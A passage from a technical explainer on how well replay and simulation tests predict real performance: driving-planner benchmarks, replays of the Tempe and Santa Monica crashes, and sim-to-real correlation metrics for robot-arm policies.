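The figure of 90 is a loose upper bound because it counts each mistake as 300 bad steps, even if the mistake comes near the end. A car that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 41 bad steps. Most real planners recover from most small errors, so they should do much better than that. But two planners that each make mistakes in 0.1% of recorded situations would get the same score on a replay, even though one could average 0.3 bad steps on the road and the other 41.

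Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner over several rounds of interaction, so that it experiences the results of its own actions. VIRAL's student policy, which controlled half of its simulated training runs, benefited from the same idea. The equivalent for a test on recorded drives is to check what the planner does from positions the human driver never occupied.

### Simulating four seconds from a real image

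*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark from the University of Tübingen, NVIDIA and several partners, keeps the recorded sensor data but no longer asks whether the planner copied the human. The planner receives real camera and lidar data once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulator then moves the car along this path on an overhead map, while other road users follow their recorded paths. The score for each scene is

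$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC drops to zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC drops to zero if the car leaves the road. Either failure makes the whole score zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time margin before a collision, EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. Choosing a different lane no longer counts as an error if the choice is safe.

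The NAVSIM team also removed easy scenes, in which a car that kept its speed and direction scored more than 0.8, and scenes in which the human driver's own path scored less than 0.8. This lowered the average score for keeping speed and direction from 79% to 22%. In the final test set, planners with cameras or lidar scored between 83 and 84, well above the 65.6 scored by a network that knew only the car's own motion and the command. Human drivers scored 94.8.

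The formula still gives timid driving a fairly high score. A car that brakes gently to a halt makes no progress, but it can keep up to 7/12 of the points (58%) if it incurs no other penalties. Other road users also don't react to the planner's driving, so it can cut in front of a car that would have to brake hard in real traffic.

How well the score predicts closed-loop driving depends on the simulator and on the planners being compared. In a Bosch study, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Across eight systems, rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Across seven systems, they report a correlation of -0.36 between L2 error and Bench2Drive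 results, although the figures in their table give -0.14. A useful error measure should have a correlation close to -1, since lower error should mean better driving. Both results are rough because they cover so few systems, but the contrast is large and fits what Dauner's team found on nuPlan.

SafeDrive did much worse in the closed loop than NAVSIM suggested. It had the best NAVSIM figures of the eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises. Their figures only weakly support that explanation, because two of the systems that moved ahead of SafeDrive on Bench2Drive had made less progress on NAVSIM. The systems also differ in their networks, sensors and training data, any of which might explain the result.

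### Rendering the views a recording lacks

NAVSIM still doesn't test how a planner handles the situations its own plan leads to. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) adds a second stage of testing that starts where the first plan might have ended. NAVSIM v2 is based on this method.

Cao and colleagues reconstruct each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting before testing any planner. This technique represents the scene as many small, translucent blobs, adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded photographs, and can then render the scene from a nearby position. The researchers choose positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road. For each position, they render the camera images and give the car a plausible recent motion.

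The planner first plans from the real images, and then again from each of the rendered views, of which there are 12 per scene on average. If $s_1$ is its score on the real images and $s_2^{(i)}$ its score from rendered position $x_i$, the total is

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_2^{(i)}, \qquad \hat{w}_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the point where the planner's first path ended, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a view's weight falls with distance. If the first plan drifts to the right, most of the weight goes to views from the right, so the score depends mostly on how well the planner recovers from there. All the images exist in advance, so a computer can run the views in parallel. The planner makes about 13 plans per scene, while a closed-loop test of the same eight seconds needs 80.

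Cao and colleagues compared the results with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, versus 0.83 for a single stage. This is a modest gain, raising $R^2$, the share of the variation in closed-loop scores that the test accounts for, from 0.7 to 0.8. The comparison didn't test the quality of the rendered images, because nuPlan can't simulate cameras, so all 83 planners received exact object positions in both tests.

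The researchers checked the rendered images separately, using a camera-based planner trained only on real data. When they replaced the real images at the recorded position with rendered ones, the planner's accuracy in marking out roads and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. From the displaced positions, its planning score fell to 44.2, while its accuracy barely changed. This suggests that most of the drop in planning score came from the unfamiliar position and little from rendering flaws.

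In March 2026, the best camera-based systems on the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard scored close to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner given perfect information about the scene. DrivoR scored 54.5, and PDM-Closed scored 56.6. The network given only the car's own motion scored 14.1, so this test does not have the weakness that Zhai and colleagues exposed.

### Driving through a reconstructed scene

Reconstruction can also close the loop completely, by rendering a new camera image after every action. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), a survey, names AlpaSim as a recent example that uses photorealistic sensor data. The survey classes the original NAVSIM as an open-loop test, version 2 as in between, and Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop. A reconstruction gets less reliable the further the car strays from where the cameras recorded the scene. Each of Cao and colleagues' reconstructions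 took one to two hours of computing to build. Networks that generate driving video can also produce missing views, but those views may include things that weren't in the real scene.

*DriveE2E* (2025) is a closed-loop benchmark that turns real traffic scenes into simulated ones. The camera-free network from Baidu succeeded in 1% of the scenes and had the highest L2 error of the systems tested. TCP, a simple camera-based system, succeeded in 10%. The benchmark's developers take the camera-free network's poor results on both measures as a sign that comparing paths still has some value if the scenes are difficult enough. NAVSIM's results after it dropped the easy scenes also suggest this.

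All these comparisons are against results from simulators, which have faults of their own. Dauner and colleagues note that in nuPlan, objects can suddenly appear in front of a car that drives faster than the recorded one did. Simulated drivers either ignore the car or behave too passively. Cao and colleagues state that they claim no correlation with the performance of real vehicles. As of 2026, there is decent evidence that the better tests on recorded data predict scores in simulation, but almost no public evidence of how well they predict driving on a road.

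### Where replay works well

These problems affect object detection much less than planning. A detector's output for one frame doesn't affect the next frame unless the car acts on it. According to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023), a review, developers have long used open-loop tests for tasks such as detecting objects and dividing an image into road, vehicles and pavement. If a new release misses a cyclist that the previous one found, engineers can examine the exact frames where it happened.

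Replay is also repeatable. A planner without random elements gets the same NAVSIM score every time, whereas Wang and colleagues report a variation of around 5 points out of 100 between CARLA runs of the same system. A developer can therefore tell from a replay whether a change lowered the software's score by one point, but would need many closed-loop runs to be sure.

Open-loop scores may also be more useful inside one company than on a public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo researchers who trained increasingly large versions of one network design. Closed-loop failures fell with open-loop error in a regular mathematical relationship, but that relationship did not carry over to other designs. A company comparing this month's model with last month's is usually comparing versions of the same design.

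Even for detection, the recordings have to resemble what the new software will encounter. If a new release drives closer to parked cars, its cameras will view the gaps between them from angles missing from the old logs, so a perfect score on those logs is weak evidence that it will detect a child standing there.

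## Replaying real crashes through newer software

After a crash, engineers can run the car's sensor log through a newer version of its software and check whether that version would have reacted in time. The best-documented example comes from Tempe, Arizona, where a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road on the night of 18 March 2018. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber to play back the sensor data and built a timeline from it.

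### The last six seconds in Tempe

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
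| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the pedestrian at about 107 metres, but the software then failed to predict her path correctly. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it predicted that the object would stay still. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. She was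 walking across the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Another design choice then delayed the braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the software held off braking for one second. Uber wanted that second to rule out false alarms and let the employee take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The employee had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up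 about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but the one-second delay also mattered a great deal. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Based on police measurements of the road surface, it could have stopped in about 21 metres under full braking. If it had started braking then, and the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, it would still have slowed to roughly 14 mph by the point of impact.

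### Uber's replay

Uber's new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer held back emergency braking, and it braked even if that would only soften the impact. When the NTSB asked what difference these changes would have made, Uber replayed the crash through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, this version identified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid hitting her.

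The new version recognised the danger about 3.3 seconds sooner than the original software, but it did not detect her earlier, since the original had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. With 4 seconds to go, the car was about 76 metres away and could have stopped by braking at a steady 2.6 metres per second squared, little more than a third of what the old software allowed. If the new version did identify her at 88 metres, the rest of Uber's claim follows from simple arithmetic and hardly depends on how good the simulator was.

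The recording could support the test only until the new version braked, between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds into the 5.6 seconds after the first detection. The rest had to be computed, which requires an assumption about how the pedestrian would react. She looked over her shoulder towards the car about a second before impact, and might have stopped or hurried if it had been slowing down.

It is unclear whether the first part used recorded input. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that Uber simulated "the sensor data from the crash". The final report instead describes a simulation of the circumstances, with "all environmental features and known pedestrian positions", which would fit a rebuilt scene. If Uber gave the software a clean track of the pedestrian's positions, it removed the unstable classifications that had caused the failure, and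 the result would be much weaker evidence about perception. Both documents give the results as Uber reported them, and neither mentions the NTSB running a simulation itself.

The engineers also knew which crash they had to prevent and had six months to work on the software. It would have been alarming if the new version still hit this pedestrian, so passing the test is a minimum requirement. It provides little evidence about how the software would handle other pedestrians who cross in unexpected places. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Recordings of those encounters, if Uber had kept them, would have made a better test, as long as the engineers had not used them to develop the changes.

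Ordinary drives would also have shown how often the new version braked unnecessarily. Uber had used the one-second delay because it feared false alarms, and a replay of a fatal crash can't reveal them because braking is the right response throughout. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

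Another simulation in the NTSB's report is less affected by hindsight because it tested Volvo's own emergency braking, which came with the XC90. Uber had switched this system off while its software was driving. Volvo simulated how the system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It avoided her by slowing enough for her to walk clear, so the result depends on the assumption that she kept walking at a constant speed.

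Thatcham Research, a British organisation, then re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This test is better evidence than Uber's replay because real sensors had to detect a physical object and Volvo had designed the system before the crash.

### A simulation that reacts a second too soon

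Rebuilding a recorded scene in simulation can change how the same software behaves. *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, a 2019 paper by Wagner, Groh and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, demonstrated this with a prototype car. The car drove itself at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane while another car cut in from the left and braked. The researchers recorded the prototype's sensor measurements and reference positions accurate to a centimetre, converted the recording into a simulated scene, and ran the same driving software in it.

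On the road, the prototype braked and stayed in its lane, but in the simulation it reacted about a second earlier and began to move into the left lane. One difference was that the real sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 metres too far away. At 100 km/h, a car covers that distance in 0.05 seconds, so this error explains only about a twentieth of the difference in reaction time.

Most of the rest came from a delay in the real sensor data. The prototype's perception software estimated another car's speed mostly from changes in its position, which takes time, so the estimate lagged behind the real speed. The simulator needed positions and speeds that agreed with each other, so the researchers fitted smooth curves to the positions and calculated the speeds from the curves, which removed the lag. The simulated prototype therefore received the other car's lower speed almost as soon as that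 car braked. This happened even when the researchers built the scene from the prototype's own sensor readings, because the curves corrected those readings too.

Wagner and colleagues calculated the risk of an accident at each moment and found that it was more than ten times higher in the real drive than in either simulation. They also simulated 300 variations of the manoeuvre, but the results clustered around the risk from the first simulation, so they were also far too low. The researchers expected this because they had not yet built the sensor models with realistic delays that they propose as a remedy.

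The study covers one manoeuvre, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it can happen whenever engineers turn a log into a cleaned-up list of positions and speeds. Replaying the raw sensor data avoids that conversion, although the software must still run with the same delays as on the car's own computer.

Uber's conclusion about Tempe would hold even with an error of this size. If the new version had started braking 3 seconds before impact instead of 4, the car would have needed to decelerate at about 3.6 metres per second squared, only half the old limit. In a scene where the car has only a second or two to react, the same error could change the replay's result from a collision to a near miss.

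### Fatal crashes without a sensor log

Most crashes involve cars that record no camera or lidar data, so there is nothing to replay. In a 2021 Waymo study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used police reports and related material to work out how the vehicles had moved before 72 fatal crashes. The crashes happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, an area Waymo's robotaxis later served. The researchers then replaced one human-driven vehicle at a time with a simulated Waymo car and aligned the paths so that a similar conflict would arise.

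This produced 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the Waymo car replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's move. It avoided 82% of these crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and the outcome was much the same as in the real crash.

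Waymo argues for this method on the grounds that fatal crashes are too rare to measure on the road. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that showing a statistically significant effect on fatal crashes would take over 10 billion miles of driving. Waymo had reported 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, less than 3% of that distance. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes the study as the first evaluation of its kind published by a company, and notes that the software avoided or mitigated all 20 simulated crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) describes the study as intended to prove that Waymo's robot drivers are safer than humans.

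The perfect score in the first group is unsurprising, because replacing a driver who was drunk or ran a red light with software that obeys traffic rules removes the cause of the crash. The second group is a harder test, but police reports contain no sensor data, so the simulation had to supply all of the software's input. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that police reports alone are a limited basis for such simulations. They ran each case once, without varying the uncertain speeds and positions or the software's performance, and a small timing error could have changed some of the outcomes.

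Choosing cases by their outcome also biases the comparison with people. Every crash in the sample was fatal, so the human drivers' success rate is zero by construction, and the sample excludes anyone who escaped a similar situation. It also omits crashes that only software would cause. The Tempe car failed because its software kept discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions, a fault that no collection of human crashes would contain. Waymo has since recalled its software over its behaviour around school buses and on flooded roads. Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating their results as a comprehensive estimate of safety, partly because widely deployed automated cars may have different crashes.

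A later study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), addressed the unfair human baseline by comparing Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the developing conflict. In 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

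The researchers note that no human drives with such constant attention, which makes the model a demanding standard. But the result suggests that most of the software's advantage over the original drivers came from paying attention. A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to conclude much about any further advantage.

### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo again used a model of an attentive human driver after one of its robotaxis hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the child had minor injuries, according to Waymo, and that federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*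 (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's model.

If both figures are right, the difference mattered for the child, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But while the 6 mph figure describes what the car did, the 14 mph figure comes from a simulation and is sensitive to the assumed reaction time. If the car and the human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, a typical value for hard braking, then braking about a quarter of a second earlier would account for the whole difference. A modelled human who reacted a tenth of a second faster would have hit the child at under 12 mph.

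Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) took the incident as a sign that an AI would react faster than a person, but added that "it's not that simple". The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* asked whether it is reasonable to expect automated cars to avoid accidents that a human would probably have had. The answer depends on which human the company chooses for the comparison. Waymo modelled a driver in "this same situation", which presumably includes approaching at 17 mph.

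A careful driver might have been going more slowly. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation and noted that the collision happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) describes the investigation as the second recent federal one into how Waymo's cars behave near children.

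The effect of a lower approach speed is easy to estimate. For a car that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$,

$$v_0^2 - v_1^2 = 2ad$$

where $v_0$ is its speed before braking and $v_1$ its speed at contact. Waymo's figures give $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that approached at just under 16 mph, the square root of 253, would have stopped before reaching the child. For the modelled human, who brakes later, the corresponding speed is a little under 10 mph. An attentive person who had slowed to 9 mph for the school would therefore have avoided the collision, despite reacting more slowly than the robotaxi. Waymo's 2021 study had itself stressed the importance of driving in a way that avoids such conflicts in the first place, but the comparison with a 14 mph impact begins only once the child is already in the road.

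## Comparing robot-arm success in simulation and on the real arm

Researchers can easily check simulated results for a robot arm on a table, whereas nobody can rerun the Tempe or Santa Monica collision on a real street. They can run a policy in a simulator, run the same policy on the physical arm with the objects in the same places, and compare the two success rates. Several teams have done this since 2024, mostly to find out whether a simulator can replace some of the slow testing on hardware. The better simulators rank the policies in roughly the right order, but their success rates can be too high or too low by dozens of percentage points.

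### A simulator for policies trained on real data

Much of this work builds on a method that Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. The team, from Google DeepMind and three Californian universities, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two robot arms that many laboratories use. SIMPLER is meant for testing policies in simulation after developers have trained them on real demonstrations, whereas VIRAL's humanoid policy was trained in simulation and then moved to a real robot.

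The researchers corrected the two differences they expected to matter most, how the arm moves and how the scene looks, rather than trying to copy each real scene exactly. To match the movement, they tuned the simulated arm's joints against recordings of the real arm, as VIRAL's team later did with its robot's fingers. Before this adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a Coke can that the real one had picked up. To match the appearance, they pasted a photograph of the real room behind the simulated arm and objects, then copied the colours and textures of the real objects onto the simulated ones.

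The simulated arm's appearance strongly affected some policies. Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference. This is good evidence for the simulator, because the weakness showed up in simulation before anyone had looked for it on the real arm.

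Errors in the simulated physics mattered less. Varying the weight of the can and the friction of the gripper and drawers changed success rates by up to 15%, but the policies ranked in nearly the same order. All the tasks involved rigid objects, which are the easiest to simulate, so the result may not hold for cloth or food.

### Pearson's r and rank violations

Researchers usually judge such a simulator with two numbers. Let $R_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ on the real arm, $S_i$ its success rate in simulation, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ the averages over all $N$ policies. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

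$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ equals 1 if the policies' success rates in simulation and on the real arm, plotted against each other, lie on a straight line with any upward slope. It equals 0 if the two rates have no linear relationship. For example, three policies that succeed 90, 80 and 70% of the time on the real arm and 9, 8 and 7% of the time in simulation have an $r$ of 1.

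Li and colleagues had two other objections to $r$. It penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the relationship is curved. And when all the policies are about equally good on the real arm, a few lucky or unlucky trials can change $r$ drastically. They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each pair of policies, the violation is

$$V_{ij} = \begin{cases} |R_i - R_j| & \text{if } (S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

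and the score is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} V_{ij}$$

For each policy, MMRV takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator misorders with it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If there are only two policies and the simulator swaps them, the MMRV is 0.02 when their real success rates are 90% and 88%, and 0.60 when they are 90% and 30%. An MMRV of zero means that the simulator misordered no policies with different real success rates. The simulator with success rates of 9%, 8% and 7% would also score zero.

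On three tasks with six versions of policies, SIMPLER did well on both measures. The researchers compared it with two alternatives:

| Method of ranking the policies | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error against recorded human actions | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER, averaged over randomized scenes | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER, matched to the real scene | 0.924 | 0.056 |

The first method is the robot-arm version of the open-loop scoring that misled researchers on nuScenes, and it also performed poorly here. The second method, which applies domain randomization from training to testing, performed worse than matching the scene. Li and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar visuals disrupting some policies more than others.

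The six policies were fairly easy to rank, however. Three were the same network at different stages of training, including one from the beginning, and any usable simulator should rank a barely trained network below a finished one. Choosing between two good policies is harder. The researchers write that they don't intend simulation to replace real trials completely.

### The right order with the wrong success rates

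Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and several universities, automated much of the manual work in *SimFoundry*. Their system turns one video of a table into a simulated scene with movable objects. They tested three to five policies on each of seven tasks. Each policy takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. They report an average $r$ of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018.

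For the three hardest tasks, the team first gave the policies extra training on 50 real demonstrations per task. These are the results, with success rates in per cent:

| Task | π0, real / simulated | π0.5, real / simulated | GR00T N1.6, real / simulated | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 100 / 34 | 100 / 64 | 40 / 0 | 0.883 | 0 |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 48 / 4 | 60 / 20 | 32 / 0 | 0.915 | 0 |
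| Throw away trash | 20 / 0 | 48 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0.910 | 0.067 |

In the dish-stacking row, the real success rates average 80%, so the three policies deviate from the average by 20, 20 and -40 points. The simulated rates average 32.7%, with deviations of 1.3, 31.3 and -32.7. This gives

$$r = \frac{20 \times 1.3 + 20 \times 31.3 + 40 \times 32.7}{\sqrt{2400 \times 2051}} = \frac{1960}{2219} = 0.883$$

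The MMRV is zero because GR00T came last in both tests and the other two policies tied on the real arm, so their order in simulation did not affect it. Yet in simulation π0 failed in two thirds of its attempts and scored 30 points below π0.5, while on the real arm both policies stacked the dishes every time.

Neither good score is strong evidence when there are only three policies. A simulator that ordered them at random would put GR00T last a third of the time. If simulated and real success were unrelated and the scores were normally distributed, an $r$ at least this far from zero would still occur in about 31% of such comparisons. With three policies, $r$ would have to exceed 0.997 to pass the conventional 5% test. The case for SimFoundry rests on all seven tasks together, where the correlation was at least 0.81 in every task and four of the tasks had five policies.

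MMRV can count a tie in simulation as a violation, as in the trash row. π0 and GR00T both failed every simulated attempt, but π0 succeeded 20% of the time on the real arm. The formula therefore gives GR00T a violation of 20 points (0.20), and dividing by the three policies gives an MMRV of 0.067.

Across these three tasks, the policies succeeded about 50% of the time on the real arm and 14% in simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues explain that a few difficult steps can lower success on a long task, so they started the simulated robot partway through, for instance with the drawer already open. In the dish task, simulated success rose to 64, 80 and 24%, and $r$ rose to 0.961. But the simulated robot did only part of each task while the real arm did all of it, so these aren't corrected success rates. With the drawer open, π0.5 stored the marker in 76% of simulated attempts, compared with 60% of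 real attempts at the whole task.

The simulator was too hard in some cases, but it was too easy when GR00T N1.7 had to clear a table. The model succeeded in 28% of simulated attempts and 8% of real ones. A developer therefore couldn't correct SimFoundry's success rates by adding the same number of points to all of them.

The team also ran the same policies in PolaRiS, a 2025 system for testing policies in reconstructed scenes. The correlation $r$ averaged only about 0.31, and the MMRV about 0.23. On the cup-in-bowl task, GR00T N1.6 had the lowest success rate on the real arm and the highest in PolaRiS. On the trash task, all three policies scored zero in PolaRiS, so $r$ was undefined.

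This comparison puts PolaRiS at a disadvantage. Its correlations with real-arm results improve when the policies first get a little training on its simulated data, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped that step for both systems, so their results don't show how well PolaRiS works when used as intended. The comparison still shows that the same policies can rank very differently in two simulators that aim to reproduce the same real scenes.

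### Too optimistic or too pessimistic

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, October 2026) tested five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects, once in simulation and once on a real arm, with the same weights both times. The arm was an SO-101, which is 3D-printed from parts that cost $120 to $150, and the simulation was a copy of Hickok's set-up. None of the policies had trained on real data from that set-up. One of the five was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code to control the arm and left the grasping to another of the policies, Galaxea 0.5.

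| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The MMRV is zero, but Hickok gives a 95% confidence interval that reaches 0.169. The order on the real arm is also partly uncertain, since π0.5 finished ahead of MolmoAct2 with eight successes to seven.

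The policy had the same outcome in simulation and on the real arm in 158 of the 225 pairs. It succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only on the real arm in 10. If the two tests had been equally hard, these 67 disagreements should have split about evenly, so the simulated test was clearly easier.

Hickok attributes much of the difference to a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in simulation, so the real arm knocked it out of place more easily. In the bin tasks, the robot had to drop objects into the bin without moving it by more than half an inch. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Knocking the bin caused five of the agent's 16 failures on the real arm. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects in simulation to between 0.7 and 0.9 times their real size, which presumably made them easier to grip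 and fit into tight spaces.

Some of the drop in success on the real arm may also come from unfamiliar images rather than faulty physics. The simulated trials used the standard background from training, while the real arm stood in a room that was new to the policies. Correcting the bin's weight in the simulator would be simple, but someone has to notice the error first, and here the real trials revealed it.

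*DREAM*, by Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tokyo, found the opposite bias. Their system also reconstructs a workspace from a short video. They trained three policies on real demonstrations of two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and putting two pieces of fruit on a plate. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in five of the six comparisons and the same in the sixth. The MMRV was zero for both tasks, and the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, both below the 0.997 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with three policies.

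Sato and colleagues don't explain why the simulator was pessimistic, and the result may be due to chance. They measured success over 15 trials, so one trial equals 6.7 percentage points, and each gap is only one or two trials. Even if the simulator had no bias, all five gaps would be in the same direction about one time in 16.

The biases may be opposite because a policy does better in the kind of scene it trained on. Hickok's policies learned their tasks in simulation and succeeded less often on the real arm. The policies in DREAM and in SimFoundry's three hardest tasks trained on real demonstrations and succeeded less often in simulation. None of the three papers tests this explanation, and SimFoundry's table-clearing task doesn't fit it, because the policies did better in simulation there without any training on SimFoundry's scenes.

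Hickok recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success. This is reasonable for his simulator, but on SimFoundry's dish task, π0 succeeded in 34% of simulated attempts and in every real one. Subtracting a fixed correction from the simulated score doesn't work either. In Hickok's tests, subtracting MolmoAct2's 9-point gap from π0.5's simulated score would have predicted 40% real success, but π0.5 succeeded in 18% of real attempts.

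### When the lighting, layout or wording changes

Developers also want to know which conditions make a policy fail. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of five policies on a real arm and in three simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers used nine tabletop tasks, seven of them in SIMPLER, and made four kinds of change: they altered the image's blur, contrast and lighting, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, or swapped in objects that were new to the policy. They ran 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones, with five real attempts for each combination of policy, task and change.

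The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between simulated and real results. This is Pearson's $r$ calculated on the policies' ranks instead of their success rates.

| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, contrast and lighting | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

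REALM did best on average and also had the lowest average mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), at 0.030, compared with 0.060 for VLA-Arena and 0.128 for SIMPLER. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but its ranking under visual changes was unrelated to the real one. Under visual changes, SIMPLER had a slightly higher rank correlation than REALM but more than twice the MMRV, 0.102 against 0.046, because the policies it misordered differed more on the real arm.

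Each entry in this table is weak evidence on its own, because a random ordering of five policies reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The averages are more reliable, but less so than averages over four independent tests would be, because every row uses the same five policies.

A developer who only wanted the best policy would have done equally well with REALM or VLA-Arena, because π0.5 ranked first in both under every kind of change. On the real arm, π0.5 was also best under changes to layout, wording and objects, but GR00T N1.7 was best under visual changes. REALM's better average therefore comes from ranking the policies below first place more accurately.

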